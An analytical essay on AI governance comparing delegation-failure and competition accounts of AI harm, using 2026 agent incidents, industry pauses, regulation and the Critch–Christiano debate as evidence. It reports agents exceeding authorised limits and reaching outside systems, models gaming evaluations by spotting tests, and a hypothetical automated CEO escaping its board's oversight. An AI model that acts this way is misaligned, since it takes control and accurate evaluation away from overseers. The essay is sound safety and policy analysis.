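In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents had exceeded the limits set for them, in some cases reaching other organisations' systems. By the end of July, according to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI's incident had forced the company to pause training.

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing the incident and preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's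 largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the two-week pause the first time the company had paused any development over safety.

The delegation account explains the pause well, though not exactly. In September, OpenAI reported that some of the paused work had resumed under stronger controls while other work remained paused, so the company seems to have tied each restart to its own ability to oversee the work. But the incident happened during testing, while the pause covered training. Astra also hadn't disobeyed anyone. According to Fortune, OpenAI said that Astra took no part in the incident, and the Critical level concerns what a model could do for a malicious user as well as what it might do by itself. The delegation account therefore explains one of OpenAI's two reasons much better than the other.

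The incentive account explains why the pause was short and partial. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing or restricting some of their work, "but neither is stopping". Anthropic first responded that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Yet OpenAI had paused with no agreement in place and with its main rival saying it had no need to do the same. Less than two weeks later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

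Events in September are harder to reconcile with the view that competition prevents costly pauses. After another agent exceeded its limits, OpenAI said it would stop all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, meaning they would no longer act through software tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), that the company had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI accepted a real commercial cost by withholding a finished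 product while its competitors kept selling theirs, and the reported reason closely matches the definition of failed delegation.

OpenAI itself decides when its oversight is good enough. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it reported that it had restarted its largest training run on 28 August. About three weeks later, the agent that prompted the new pause exceeded its limits. Competition may have led the company to restart too soon, or the company may have restarted in good faith and nobody yet knows how to oversee such systems well. Evaluators like those Amodei proposed could help determine which explanation is right if they could see what the company knew about its safeguards when it restarted.

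### Reputation and legal exposure

A company that pauses after an embarrassing incident may also be protecting its name or trying to avoid lawsuits, and those incentives can make pausing the more profitable choice. Suppose a two-week pause would cost a developer $500 million, and carrying on would mean a 5% chance of an incident that cost it $20 billion in fines and lost customers. The expected loss from carrying on is $1 billion, so even a developer that cared only about money would pause. If outsiders bore most of the damage and the developer stood to lose only $5 billion from an incident, its expected loss would be $250 million, and it would carry on.

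A pause can therefore fit both accounts. Advocates of the incentive account could explain any pause by counting every motive as an incentive, but that would be the same mistake as calling every harm a failure of delegation. The useful version of the account is about pressure towards risk, and a pause made to avoid a scandal shows that some pressure pushes against risk, as it does in aviation.

The timing of OpenAI's pause on part of its Astra work is weak evidence that fear of scandal was not the only cause. If it were, companies would pause after the public learned of a problem, but OpenAI acted on its own early test results, when no outsider had complained about the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. But the decision came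 only weeks after the July incident, when another failure would have looked especially bad, and OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release the model.

OpenAI's promise may matter more than the timing. Fortune reported that the *Preparedness Framework* had committed the company to pausing at the Critical level. The April 2025 text requires safeguards during development, which amounts to a pause if they aren't ready. A published promise is harder to abandon than caution alone. New laws in California and the European Union may make it harder still, and OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices fit them. If the promise helped to produce the August pause, companies lose a useful restraint when they replace promises with intentions. An Anthropic board member compared the old approach to tying oneself to the mast, and the comparison is apt because a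 company should expect to want to break its promise later.

The public record is also biased, because it contains only the pauses that companies chose to announce, and announcing a pause can improve a company's reputation. A developer that found a problem and carried on would not appear in it. We can therefore tell from the record that pauses happen, but not how often competition prevented one.

### What 272 experts thought

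*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, shows how seriously specialists take competition. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. Of the 272 participants, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For most questions, participants rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

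For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make practical and cost-effective efforts.

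| Risk | Mean severity out of 5, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, competitive dynamics ranked second of 24 risks by severity, though the top three are tied after rounding. It was not among the top five when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks led that list with 26.8%. The experts thought practical measures would cut the chance of a competitive catastrophe by more than half, a larger proportional reduction than for the other two risks in the top three. They may have considered competition easier to deal with, but they were not asked which measures would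 work, and different experts probably imagined different ones.

These figures are the opinions of experts who had no record of accurate forecasting. Earlier research has found that specialists give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues.

Another reason the figures don't favour either account is that the study described competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts who rated the risk were therefore judging how bad the results of such a race would be, with its effect on safety already assumed. The categories also overlap, since a disaster caused by a dangerous model released in a hurry could belong in two of the table's rows. AI misalignment, the risk closest to the delegation account, received about 17% with no new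 measures and 9% with practical ones, close to the figures for competition.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for the same 24 risks and found that almost none acknowledged competitive dynamics. The sample left out several leading AI developers because their shares are not publicly traded, so the result is little evidence about the companies competing to develop AI. The other companies' silence is weak evidence either way, because a company that admitted to cutting safety because of its rivals would be giving evidence to anyone who later sued it.

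## Which remedies does each account recommend, and do they work?

People who trace these harms to failed delegation want AI systems that users can understand, instruct and stop, and records of who asked each system to do what. People who trace them to competitive incentives want liability, rules that bind every rival, and agreements that each side can verify. Governments adopted remedies of both kinds in 2026. A useful test of any remedy is what it would achieve if the other problem remained unsolved.

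### Systems that people can understand, instruct and stop

Some delegation remedies are easy to apply and work well. In Abdullah X's experiment, a fuller instruction stopped the agents' violations, and Uber's later software braked for Herzberg in simulation. But both repairs fixed known weaknesses, and new ones are becoming harder to find. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, so developers may miss a dangerous ability before release.

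If nobody can predict what an agent will do, a person can approve its actions one at a time. Reid and colleagues describe such checkpoints but warn that oversight can saturate before people can intervene. Suppose a company runs 200 agents, each agent asks for approval 15 times an hour, and a careful reviewer needs 20 seconds for each request. The company would need 17 people doing nothing else. If it reviewed only the riskiest 2% of requests, one person could do the work in 20 minutes of each hour, but the oversight would then depend on the rule that selects those requests.

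The last resort is to stop the system. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), California's governor signed an order in September that contemplates a "kill switch" verified by the government. Tam's *United States*, a legal summary from November 2026, describes bipartisan bills in Congress that include ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, though none had become law. A switch helps an owner who wants to stop a system and can't, but not one who would lose the market by stopping. The lorry makers, for example, could have withdrawn their untested systems at any time.

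Owners who share a system also have to decide how many of them must agree to stop it. Suppose five companies share an AI system that runs a port. Each, judging independently, would recognise a real emergency 60% of the time and raise a false alarm on 5% of ordinary days. If any one company can stop the system, they will stop it in 99% of emergencies but also on 23% of ordinary days. If three must agree, they will almost never stop it by mistake but will miss about a third of emergencies. A sensible compromise would let any company pause the system and let a majority restart it.

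That compromise works less well if the five companies compete, because one of them could pause the port on the day a rival's cargo is due. They could discourage this by charging for false alarms, but the charge would also make an honest company hesitate.

### Records of who authorised an agent

When an agent buys, books or signs on someone's behalf, the other party doesn't know whose agent it is or what it is allowed to do. In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed a solution called authenticated delegation, which extends the login protocols that many websites already use. The agent carries three digital credentials. One identifies the person, another identifies the agent, and the person issues the third to authorise that agent to act within stated limits.

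Suppose a haulier authorises an agent to buy up to £1,000 of fuel before Friday. The fuel company's computer checks the agent's credentials and sells it £900 of fuel. If the agent then requests £5,000 of fuel, the computer rejects the request. The limit applies whether the agent misread its instructions or a fraudster manipulated it, because the check happens outside the agent, as with the software guards in Abdullah X's and Kanchi's experiments.

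Also in 2025, Alan Chan and colleagues included such credentials in a broader proposal for "agent infrastructure", meaning shared technical systems that attribute actions to particular agents and people, shape how agents interact, and detect and undo harmful actions. Some of this infrastructure would address cooperation failures as well as control failures, for example by letting the two cars described by Sourbut and colleagues check each other's commitments to take turns.

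In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the gaps on which other controls depend. Credentials also have an incentive problem, because a haulier that pays for them gains little until fuel companies ask for them, and fuel companies won't ask while few agents carry them. Large platforms could break the deadlock by refusing agents without credentials, which would make it in everyone's interest to adopt them.

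If competition stays as it is, credentials prevent only the harms that principals didn't authorise. Every untested lorry could carry perfect records showing that its maker approved the release and its owner approved the journey. The records would still be useful after harm occurs, because a court can't make anyone pay for the damage without knowing whose agent caused it.

### When developers spend safety on speed

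A remedy that makes AI systems safer can also change how people use them. From 2022, Robert Trager, Eoghan Stafford, Allan Dafoe and colleagues modelled this effect using what they call a safety-performance trade-off. In these models, a developer with limited resources chooses how capable and how safe to make a system. Extra capability helps the developer beat rivals but raises the chance of disaster. If researchers find a better safety technique, the developer can keep the system as capable as before and run less risk, or add capability until the risk is as high as it was or higher.

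Suppose an AI driving system causes five serious crashes a year for every 1,000 lorries, and a new version halves the rate. Hauliers now trust it with city deliveries and night driving, so they use it in 3,000 lorries instead of 1,000. Total crashes rise from 5 to 7.5 a year, even though the risk per lorry has halved. If use had only doubled, the total would have stayed the same.

Whether the roads have become more dangerous depends on what the extra 2,000 lorries replaced. If they replaced lorries whose human drivers caused four serious crashes a year per 1,000 lorries, then serious crashes have fallen from 13 to 7.5 a year. If they make journeys nobody made before, serious crashes have risen from 5 to 7.5 a year.

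A slightly fuller example shows why a developer might choose to give up a safety gain. Suppose it earns $40 million for each unit of capability, p, because every step ahead of its rivals brings more customers. The chance of a disaster is a × p², where a measures how dangerous the technology is. A disaster would cost the developer $1 billion and outsiders another $1 billion. In millions of dollars, the developer's expected profit is

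40p − 1,000ap²

which is highest when p = 0.02/a. With an older safety technique, a is 0.01, and a better one halves it to 0.005. The table also shows what happens if the law makes the developer pay the outsiders' losses. The combined benefit is the developer's profit minus any losses that outsiders still bear. It leaves customers out.

| Who pays for a disaster, and which technique | Capability chosen | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected profit | Combined benefit |
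|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side bears its own losses, older technique | 2 | 4% | $40m | $0 |
| Each side bears its own losses, better technique | 4 | 8% | $80m | $0 |
| Developer pays for everything, older technique | 1 | 1% | $20m | $20m |
| Developer pays for everything, better technique | 2 | 2% | $40m | $40m |

Without liability, the better technique doubles the chance of disaster. The developer's profit doubles, but outsiders' expected losses rise by the same amount, so the technique brings no combined benefit. With liability, the developer still takes more risk when the technique improves, but the gain now justifies the full expected losses from that extra risk. In this example, the better technique benefits society only if the developer pays for the damage.

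The result depends on the assumption that every extra unit of capability earns another $40 million. If the developer had nothing to gain beyond a capability of 2, it would stay there, and the better technique would cut the risk from 4% to 2%. Competition keeps that gain from running out, since a company can always profit from being a little further ahead.

It also depends on capability being dangerous in itself. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the danger comes only from missing precautions. If a new technique halved the speed that teams lose by taking precautions, the five teams in the earlier example would raise their safety level from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. Reducing this loss of speed should therefore help most where the danger comes from skipped tests, as with the lorries, and least where the danger grows with the power of the system.

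The same trade-off complicates subsidies. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which Trager co-wrote, models a government that lowers the price of computing power for competing developers. Cheaper computing makes them safer only if safety improves faster than performance as they use more of it. The paper also suggests that the government should often subsidise the less careful developer, because a careless developer that falls behind will give up more safety to catch up than a careful one would.

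Studies of drivers provide some empirical evidence. In a trial with Munich taxis in the 1980s, cars with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as cars without them, apparently because their drivers took more risks. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that American seat-belt laws reduced deaths, with no clear sign that drivers had become more reckless. People don't always offset a safety gain by taking more risks, and when they do, they may offset only part of it. Neither study involved companies racing each other, the condition under which the models predict the largest effect.

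### Liability and rules that bind every rival

The incentive account's remedies aim to make the safe choice the profitable one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) helps show which pressures each remedy can address, because it separates three pressures on racing developers. Developers discount the future, they bear only part of the harm they risk, and they are in a contest that someone will win. Liability addresses the second. Winning is worth less if the winner has to pay for the damage, but a large enough prize can still be worth the risk.

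A regulator can intervene in the competition directly by slowing down unsafe developers. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) modelled this punishment and found that it generally reduced unsafe behaviour. When the punishment was very efficient, however, it also suppressed fast development in cases where the risk was low and everyone would have gained from the speed. A regulator therefore needs to know roughly how dangerous the technology is before deciding how severely to punish.

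In 2026 the Illinois General Assembly passed a milder kind of rule, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. From January 2028 these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they do. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on the result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the act as the first American law to require such audits.

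The audit requirement deals with part of the incentive problem. All large developers have to pay for an audit, so paying puts none of them at a disadvantage, and customers can read a redacted copy of the report. But the developer writes the framework that the auditor checks it against, and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act makes it harder for a company to break a promise quietly, but a company worried about its rivals may still promise less. According to Latham & Watkins, the fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. Those sums are tiny for companies of this size, so the published audit reports may matter more to them.

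The Act is also a weak remedy for failures that arise between systems. The frameworks it requires must cover dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and the developer's internal use of its models, but not how those models interact with other companies' models. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. If a developer's agent broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody, the developer might not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

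The European Union has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman said in September that it could recall a model in extreme cases. A ban from the European market is a much larger threat than Illinois's fines, and it applies equally to European and foreign companies.

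The Commission has begun cautiously, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* (December 2026) cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests. The case may depend on a question about delegation: whether the AI Act's research exemptions apply when agents exceed their limits during testing.

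The White House accord that President Trump signed with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia on 29 September 2026 relies on promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the rest. The accord also says that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

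Most of the signatories' promises are delegation remedies. For example, they promised to ensure that their models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. Making the promises together is the incentive remedy, because each company should be more willing to spend money on keeping them if the others have made them too. But no signatory faces a penalty for breaking its promises, and a company outside the accord can undercut all six. The accord also doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, even though the call for it grew out of worries about speed.

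On 3 December the companies and administration officials agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Measure | What it requires | What happens to a company that doesn't comply | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Disclosure statements, a published framework and a yearly independent audit | Fines of up to $1m, then up to $3m | Passed; disclosure begins in January 2027 and audits in January 2028 |
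| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Outside testing of the most capable models, monitoring after release and incident reports | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, restriction or recall | In force; requests for information sent |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty | Team and auditor due by 31 December, minimum control standards by 31 January 2027 |
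| California's auditor laws | Registration of AI auditors; no duty to have an audit | An audited developer may face less liability | Passed in September 2026; auditors must register from 2029 |

In CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* (2026), Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that conflicting state laws would create costs that hurt start-ups. Illinois limits this problem by applying its audit requirement only to very large developers and by accepting compliance with equivalent federal rules if Congress ever passes them. Under the incentive account, a more serious problem is that a state or country can bind only the rivals that do business there.

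### Agreements that each side can check

When rivals have no common government, they can make an agreement and inspect each other. Jervis's games show how much an inspection is worth. In the stag hunt where a state gets −5 if it holds back while its rival arms, it needs to be more than 87.5% sure of the rival before holding back makes sense. Suppose inspectors would discover the arming in time with a probability of 80%, and the state could then arm as well and get 2. Its expected result when the rival cheats rises from −5 to

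0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−5) = 0.6

With inspectors, holding back makes sense if the state is at least 58% sure its rival will hold back too. The inspectors reduce the trust that the agreement needs, but they don't make the rival more trustworthy.

Inspection can also help in the prisoner's dilemma if the other side responds to cheating. A state gets 3 if it keeps to the agreement and 4 if it arms in secret and nobody notices. If inspectors catch it in time, the other side arms too and both get 2. Cheating therefore has a higher average payoff only if inspectors catch it less than half the time. Both states also have to believe that the other would respond, which for AI would mean going back to a race that both wanted to avoid.

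*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a related result from Fudenberg and Koh (2026). In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop a technology that could cause a disaster for both. The firms may race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. A slower pace is harder to maintain when capabilities are hidden. Companies and governments hide capabilities for good commercial and military reasons, so an inspection that reveals enough to reassure a rival may also reveal something worth stealing.

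### Rules need a measure of good delegation

The incentive remedies are limited too, because a rule can only reward safety that someone can measure. In the lorry market, officials can easily check whether a firm spent the extra month testing, and everyone can count crashes. Under the White House accord, a model should not do what its developer didn't intend, and compliance with that is much harder to observe. To enforce it, an auditor needs to know what the developer intended and whether the model would depart from it in conditions nobody has tried.

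Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in November that AI companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. A duty to report incidents can't reveal those a company hasn't noticed, however large the fine.

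Poor measurement also makes large fines a weaker deterrent. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could save €300 million by skipping a safeguard. The EU's largest fine, 3% of turnover, would be €1.2 billion, so it deters the developer if the chance of getting caught is above 25%. If regulators' tests detect only one missing safeguard in ten, the expected fine is €120 million and skipping the safeguard is profitable. Better tests might detect 30%. But if they also wrongly fail 10% of the companies that kept the safeguard, skipping it raises the chance of a fine by only 20 percentage points. This adds €240 million to the expected fine, which is still less than the €300 million saved.

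How strongly a test deters the developer therefore depends on how much more often it fails careless companies than careful ones. Widening that difference is a job for researchers who study comprehension and control. If systems behave better when they recognise a test, as Bengio and colleagues warn, the difference shrinks, and a company could satisfy the regulator by training its model to pass the test.

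Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026) notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method, though the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Six companies with six auditors and six methods might all report success, and nobody could compare their results. A company that wanted to look safe at low cost would have a reason to choose the most lenient auditor, which would extend the race to the bottom to auditing. The Illinois Act and California's laws both limit financial ties between auditors and developers, but those limits don't define what counts as a well-controlled model.

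Regulators often measure something easier instead, such as the computing power used to train a model, which a developer can record fairly exactly. Illinois sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. This is a reasonable way to decide whom to audit, but two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in how well they follow their principals' instructions.

### Slowing everything down

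Some remedies work even when no one has settled what caused the harm. After the flash crash, American regulators added automatic trading pauses for individual shares. Under the "limit up-limit down" rules, a share may not trade outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

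Both accounts can explain why a trading pause might help. It gives owners time to find out what their programs are doing, and to cancel or correct an instruction such as the fund's 9% rule. It also removes the advantage of selling before everybody else, so a frightened trader has less reason to rush. If prices recover after a pause, we can't tell from that alone which effect mattered.

The rules faced a severe test on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after Chinese shares fell. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Exchange-traded funds are baskets of investments that trade like a single share, and their prices normally stay close to the value of what they hold. That morning, one large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by about 26%, while the index was never down by much more than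 5%.

The pauses probably made this worse for some funds. Professional traders keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds by trading one against the other. When some of those shares had paused or had not yet opened, the traders couldn't be sure what the fund was worth or protect themselves against a mistake, so many stayed away. Some pauses also stopped trading while prices were recovering. Exchanges later changed how they reopen paused shares.

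On the delegation account, the designers of the pauses made a mistake like the two ambulance towns'. Each pause was sensible for the share it covered, but nobody had coordinated it with the pauses in related shares and funds. An advocate of the incentive account would point to the traders who stayed away because no one paid them to accept the risk of buying when prices were unreliable. The pauses changed the form of the disorder, but we can't tell from them which account was right. The day also had its own causes, so we can't know how far prices would have fallen without the pauses.

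China's experience a few months later suggests that a pause can also give people a new reason to rush. In January 2016, Chinese regulators introduced a market-wide scheme that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market fell 5% soon after opening, paused, and reached the 7% limit within minutes of reopening. Many observers thought investors had hurried to sell before the exchange locked them in. The regulators suspended the scheme after four trading days. Investors were already nervous, so the episode doesn't prove that the scheme caused the second fall, but it fits the incentive account's prediction that people will rush to act before a pause they can see coming.

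Operators of AI agents could use the same idea, for example by limiting how many transactions an agent may make in a minute or by pausing a whole marketplace when its prices move strangely. In a shared pause, unlike the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves, nobody falls behind a rival that keeps going. The organisers would have to pause connected markets together, which the American exchanges did not do in 2015, and avoid a threshold that makes people rush to act before it is reached. A pause only gives people time to understand a problem, which helped the traders in 2010 but would not have helped the lorry makers, who already understood theirs.

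| Remedy | How it is meant to work | Evidence | What it needs from the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better testing and instructions | People foresee and prevent a system's mistakes | Abdullah X's experiment and Uber's simulations; Bengio and colleagues report that testing is getting harder | Liability or limits, so that developers don't spend the gain on speed |
| Shutdown and shared oversight | Principals can stop a system that goes wrong | Mostly argument | Owners who don't lose their market, or give rivals a chance to obstruct them, by stopping |
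| Credentials for agents | Limits sit outside the agent, and records show who authorised it | Similar guards worked in small experiments; no large trial | A reason for everyone to adopt them, and liability for what principals do authorise |
| Liability | Whoever takes a risk pays for it | Long experience with ordinary products; little with AI or with catastrophes | Records that link damage to a principal |
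| Compulsory audits and tests | All rivals bear the same cost | Aviation; Illinois's audits have not started | Tests that distinguish a well-controlled system from one that merely passes |
| Voluntary accord | Companies promise the same controls together | Too early to judge | Common measures; it also needs penalties |
| Verified agreements | Inspection reduces the trust that restraint requires | Theory and arms control, not AI | Ways to check a system's capabilities without exposing secrets |
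| Trading halts and similar pauses | People get time to think, and speed matters less | Helped in 2010; mixed in August 2015; failed in China in 2016 | Coordination across connected systems, and no reward for rushing to beat the pause |

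## Are the two accounts rivals or complements?

The two accounts seem complementary because each one's remedies depend on the other's. But researchers with similar worries about AI have argued for years over which failure matters more, and part of their disagreement is about facts. The fullest version of the argument began in 2021, when Critch published a story in which humanity ends although nobody wants it to.

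### The Production Web

The story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with software that can do a manager's job. Companies that adopt it decide and negotiate faster, and the others fall behind. The mostly automated companies trade with one another in materials, construction and utilities until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. One of them then develops software that automates engineering as well. Within a few years, most of the companies in the web have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

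People get plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can persuade a court that the companies are doing harm. Regulators can't follow the companies' deals in digital currencies, and board members can no longer tell whether their own companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone sees that the companies pursue production at humanity's expense, the factories are too well defended to stop, and people depend on them for their basic needs. The companies go on using up or destroying farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can't survive.

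Critch then retells the story with the parts rearranged, and the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. Critch calls such a process a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who performs which step.

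His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, she catches up, and different people may lead at different times. Anyone who wants to keep her away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade her alone.

In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch compares it to a control loop, like a thermostat. A company that slows down to keep people in charge loses business to companies that don't, so the economy returns to its course. He doesn't treat the pressure as an agent with aims. He also doesn't think every such process is harmful, and would welcome one in which regulators competed to find better ways of controlling AI.

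The retellings clarify the idea, but they aren't evidence that competition has this power, since Critch wrote every version and chose each ending. One reader objected that the stories assume companies will always make the most efficient change available, although large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can push back.

### Would aligned companies let their owners suffocate?

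Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, asked in the comments why the shareholders fare so badly. A company that served its shareholders would also automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could. It would then pay the proceeds to its owners, who would presumably spend some of the money on food, water and air. If the companies let their owners die, the companies' systems aren't serving those owners, which is an ordinary failure of single/single delegation. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, made much the same complaint.

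Critch replied by describing how a board might lose control of an automated chief executive. At first, the system meets the directors regularly, and they correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the system to hold fewer of them. It warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like all the others to keep the meetings, but the boards never reach such an agreement, and antitrust law may be an obstacle. Critch considers this system highly, though imperfectly, aligned, because it does what its board asks given what rivals are doing.

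Christiano thought the system was badly misaligned. Alignment research is meant to prevent systems that take their owners' property and refuse to give it back, or that behave well only when someone can check. This seems right as a point about delegation. An employee who no longer has time for weekly meetings may make more mistakes, but he doesn't usually start stealing from the company.

The directors are also easier to blame than Critch's framing suggests. He says no single source of agency causes the disaster in his stories, but a director who hears the warning and dismisses it knowingly runs a risk. If that risk is unjustified, the director is reckless, even if many other directors do the same.

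Christiano and Critch disagree partly over the word "aligned." Christiano asks whether a system is aligned, yes or no, while Critch measures alignment by degree and warns against treating a nearly aligned system as fully aligned. He points out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This calculation describes the danger well if a single lapse can ruin everything and nobody repairs lapses, but it exaggerates the danger if people or other systems can catch most lapses in time.

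They also disagree about how much it costs to look after people while competing. Christiano thinks it costs very little. His example is a group that saves 95% of its income in an economy where the average is 99%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he estimates, the group's share of it has fallen by about half. A simple model gives an even smaller loss. Suppose a small group's wealth grows at a fraction f of everyone else's rate. When the rest of the economy has grown G-fold, the group's share is its original share multiplied by

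G^(f − 1)

If growth is proportional to saving, f is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and the group keeps 69% of its original share. But the result depends heavily on f. If f is 0.9, the group keeps 40%, and if f is 0.5, it keeps only 1%.

Critch accepted that supporting people costs almost nothing in the long run. He worried about the early years of rapid automation, when companies that ignore human interests might gain much more. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A faction in A puts business efficiency above everything else and makes A more productive. Each change is too small to prompt a meeting between the leaders of A and B. By the time A can threaten B, A's leaders can't restrain the faction, and B lets a similar faction grow to keep up.

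Christiano asked why the faction should win, since people who care about human welfare can invest for the future too. He also doubted that American and Chinese widget makers, for example, would cooperate better than their governments do, because a firm that shared its methods freely would lose money. Critch replied that automated companies could still strike deals that benefited both sides. Well-aligned companies could do the same, so the reply doesn't explain why the faction has the advantage.

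Critch's better argument was that owners will start using a system once it is reliable enough to improve their own position. Humanity's survival might require a higher standard, under which systems with different owners are also safe together. Each company has every reason to pay for the lower standard but not much reason to pay for the higher one. The argument doesn't depend on a faction or on any system turning against its owner, but it does require that systems good enough for their owners can still be disastrous together.

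Carl Shulman, a co-author of the race model with Armstrong and Bostrom, doubted that they could. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. A handful of governments could therefore force a slowdown if they agreed on one. They already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. If honest AI advisers told these governments' leaders that the present course would kill everyone, including them, the leaders would have a strong motive to change it.

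Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that a race between cultures ends in human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power takes over the world. These were personal estimates, not based on a model. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

Another participant offered a case where honest advice fails. Leaders on both sides of a conflict wrongly believe that their military AI systems bargain well. The systems, sincerely trying to help, recommend automatic threats, and a malfunction in one country's attack-detection system sets the threats off. Shulman thought it unlikely that leaders would hand irreversible control to such incompetent systems, or that AI powerful enough to receive it would be so poor at forecasting the danger. The reply was that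 competition might hurry leaders into trusting a system before they had tested it for this job.

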